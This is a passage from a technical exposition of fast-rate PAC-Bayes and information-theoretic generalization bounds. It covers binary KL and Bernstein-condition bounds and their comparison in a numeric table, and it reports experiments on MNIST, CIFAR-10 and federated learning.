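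Yang, Sun and Roy (2019), in *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, trace the same obstacle in ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds without a supersample. An older proof first shows that the largest gap over all posteriors with a given KL divergence is close to its mean, and this step adds a term √(log(1/δ)/n). It then bounds the mean, which adds a term of order √(KL/n). Yang and colleagues instead bound the probability of a large weighted gap directly, which avoids both terms, and their argument works only for a weight above 1. Their result matches, up to constants, Catoni's bound from the derivation section. With λ = Cn for some C > 0 fixed in advance, that bound implies

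E[L(W, D)] ≤ ( C·E[L(W, S)] + (KL + log(1/δ))/n ) / (1 − e^(−C)).

The factor C/(1 − e^(−C)) on the training loss is always above 1. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that gives the training loss weight 1 and adds a penalty for how much the posterior's hypotheses disagree with one another on the training examples. The penalty is small for a flat posterior, whose hypotheses make nearly the same errors. But the constants are so large that with 100 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the information term alone is at least 0.98 for every choice of its parameters.

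### Comparing losses by binary KL divergence

The weight C has to be fixed before seeing the data. The binary KL divergence removes this choice. For two numbers q and p between 0 and 1, it is the KL divergence between coins with those probabilities of heads:

d(q ‖ p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)).

For a fixed hypothesis, the training loss has a mean over the bits equal to the average of its losses on the two halves. So the natural comparison is between the training loss and that average. Hellström and Durisi prove in their 2022 paper that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the supersample and the bits,

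d( training loss ‖ (training loss + held-out loss)/2 ) ≤ ( KL + log(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where both losses are averages over the posterior. The KL term may be the one for the losses. The only assumption is that losses lie between 0 and 1.

If the training loss is zero, the left side is −log(1 − held-out loss/2), so

held-out loss ≤ 2·( 1 − exp( −(KL + log(2√n/δ))/n ) ).

For a conditional KL divergence of 100 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm adds 8.3 nats and the bound is 0.022. When the losses are not close to zero, Pinsker's inequality, d(q ‖ p) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns the binary KL bound back into a square-root bound. This inequality is nearly an equality when the losses are close to 1/2, so the binary KL bound is barely tighter in that range.

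The table gives upper limits on the loss for 100 nats, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The average bounds limit the population loss, and the high-probability bounds limit the held-out loss.

| Bound | Training loss 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, square root | 0.141 | 0.161 | 0.241 | 0.441 |
| Average, one loss per pair with the best C | 0.029 | 0.082 | 0.210 | 0.475 |
| Average, using v(W) | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.174 | 0.420 |
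| Average, binary KL | 0.020 | 0.073 | 0.195 | 0.434 |
| 95% probability, square root | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.247 | 0.447 |
| 95% probability, binary KL | 0.022 | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.440 |

At zero training loss, the faster-rate bounds are five to seven times smaller than the square-root bound. At a training loss of 0.3, this advantage nearly disappears, and the one-loss bound is larger than the square-root bound. Switching from average to high-probability bounds has little effect by comparison, because the 100 nats of information are much larger than the confidence term.

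Every bound in the table uses the same value, 100 nats, for its information measure. In practice these measures differ, and the average bounds can use information about one pair at a time.

Converting the held-out loss to the population loss can lose a fast rate. Hellström and Durisi suggest doing this as before, by adding a Hoeffding term, which is of order 1/√n whatever the loss is. If each inequality gets half of δ and the training loss is zero, the binary KL bound on the held-out loss is 0.0217, and the one-sided Hoeffding term adds 0.0136, for a total of 0.035.

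Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a Chernoff bound lowers the limit on the population loss to 0.026. If n independent values between 0 and 1 have mean L, then by the Chernoff bound, with probability at least 1 − δ′, either their average a is at least L or d(a ‖ L) ≤ log(1/δ′)/n. The choice of inequality matters more for larger samples. With n = 1,000,000 and the same 100 nats, the limit is 0.0016 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.0003 with the Chernoff bound.

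### Comparing with the best hypothesis

Noisy labels keep the training loss away from zero, unless the learner memorises the noise. Grünwald and colleagues obtain fast rates in such problems by instead bounding the excess risk, which is the population loss of the trained model minus that of f*, the best hypothesis in the class.

They assume a Bernstein condition, which requires that a hypothesis almost as good as f* also has almost the same loss as f* on most examples. Formally, there are constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1 such that every hypothesis f satisfies

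E[ (ℓ(f, Z) − ℓ(f*, Z))² ] ≤ B·( E[ℓ(f, Z) − ℓ(f*, Z)] )^β.

The argument with v(W) shows why this helps. Suppose that the learner fits the training data at least as well as f* does, and let r be its excess risk. The squared differences now average at most about B·r^β, so up to constants r ≤ √(B·r^β·KL/n). Solving for r gives

r ≤ (B·KL/n)^γ, with γ = 1/(2−β).

If KL/n is 0.01 and we ignore the constants, the bound is 0.1 for β = 0, 0.046 for β = 1/2 and 0.01 for β = 1. Every bounded loss satisfies the condition with β = 0, which gives the square-root rate. Bounded squared loss and logistic loss satisfy it with β = 1.

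The classification error also satisfies the condition if f* is the true labelling and each label is flipped with the same probability p < 1/2. A hypothesis that disagrees with f* on a fraction x of inputs has an excess risk of (1−2p)·x, and the mean squared difference between its loss and that of f* is x. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = 1/(1−2p). With 10% label noise, B is 1.25. As p approaches 1/2, B grows without limit. At p = 1/2 the labels are random, as they were for the learner that picked among random labellings, whose gap was of order √(CMI/n).

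Grünwald and colleagues' theorem allows the same priors as the supersample bound, but it averages the KL divergence over the held-out half. It also requires the KL divergence to be small compared with n, and its bound holds only up to constants and log log n factors.

Converting the excess-risk bound into a generalization bound adds the term L(f*, D) − L(f*, S). This is the generalization gap of a fixed hypothesis, so its mean is zero, but in a high-probability bound it contributes a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n) unless f* has almost no loss. If f* has an error of 0.1 and n = 10,000, the gap's standard deviation is 0.003, as before. The KL term can therefore have a fast rate while the confidence term keeps the slow rate.

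*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* extends both the square-root and the fast bounds to data that arrive one step at a time and may depend on earlier decisions. Its bounds hold in expectation. The information term sums, over rounds, how much the learner's loss in each round reveals about that round's selector bit. The square-root bound is 2·√((2/n)·information), twice the usual constant. The fast bound needs a Bernstein condition with β = 1, but only for the hypotheses the learner produces. If B = 1, excess losses lie between −1 and 1, and the learner does at least as well as the comparison hypothesis on its training data, then the bound with the best choice of its free parameter is 9.3 times the information divided by n. With 100 nats and n = 10,000, the fast bound is 0.093 and the square-root bound is 0.283. An appendix gives a shifted-Rademacher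 bound under the same condition on C and η as in the ordinary setting.

### Experiments with both kinds of bound

Wang and colleagues compare a root bound with a fast-rate bound in federated learning, where the error has one part for new clients and one for new data. Both are average bounds, so the experiments do not test the high-probability theorem from the same paper. The fast-rate bound applies the weighted comparison twice. For weights a and b above 1,

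population loss ≤ a·b·(training loss) + I(W; V|Z̃,U)/(η₁K) + a·I(W; U|Z̃,V)/(η₂Kn),

where exp(2η₁) + exp(−2η₁a) ≤ 2, and η₂ and b satisfy the same condition.

The fast-rate bound multiplies the training loss by the product of the two weights. The earlier example has K = 100 clients with n = 600 examples each, a client information of 5 nats and a data information of 100 nats. With a = b = 2, the fast-rate bound is 0.222 plus four times the training loss. The root bound is 0.374 plus the training loss, so the fast-rate bound is smaller only when the training loss is below about 0.05.

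Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 170,000 parameters on MNIST and one with about a million on CIFAR-10. In each of 300 rounds, every client made five passes over its own data, and then the clients' models were averaged. To make the clients' data differ, they sorted the images by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks. They estimated the information from the losses, because the information in the weights is too hard to measure.

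Both bounds stayed below 1 and followed the measured gap closely on both data sets. On MNIST, where the training error was small, the fast-rate bound was much closer to the gap. On CIFAR-10, the training error was sizeable because the network was small and training was short, and the root bound was closer in most settings.

Hellström and Durisi found a similar pattern for ordinary training, again with average bounds. The network that separates the digits 4 and 9 reached zero training error in every run with 75, 250 and 1,000 examples, and the bound for zero training error was the tightest. With 4,000 examples, some runs made training errors, so that bound no longer applied. The binary KL bound still applied and was clearly tighter than the root bound, as it was for a larger network pretrained on other images and then adapted to CIFAR-10.

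High-probability bounds computed from the weights reach the low-loss regime less easily. Grünwald and colleagues point out that the Gaussian noise used to keep the KL term finite raises the training loss above zero, even if the original network fits its data perfectly.

A fast rate also does not help if the information grows in proportion to n, because the bound is then of order n/n, a constant. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* concludes that, for accurate learners in high-dimensional convex problems, the fast-rate bounds do not vanish either on at least one distribution in its family. The result does not cover bounds that multiply the information by a measure of the algorithm's stability, or those that first turn each loss into a random 0 or 1. It also does not rule out bounds that project and compress the model before measuring its information,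 which Sefidgaran and colleagues used in 2025 to get a rate of 1/√n on problems where the earlier information bounds had failed.
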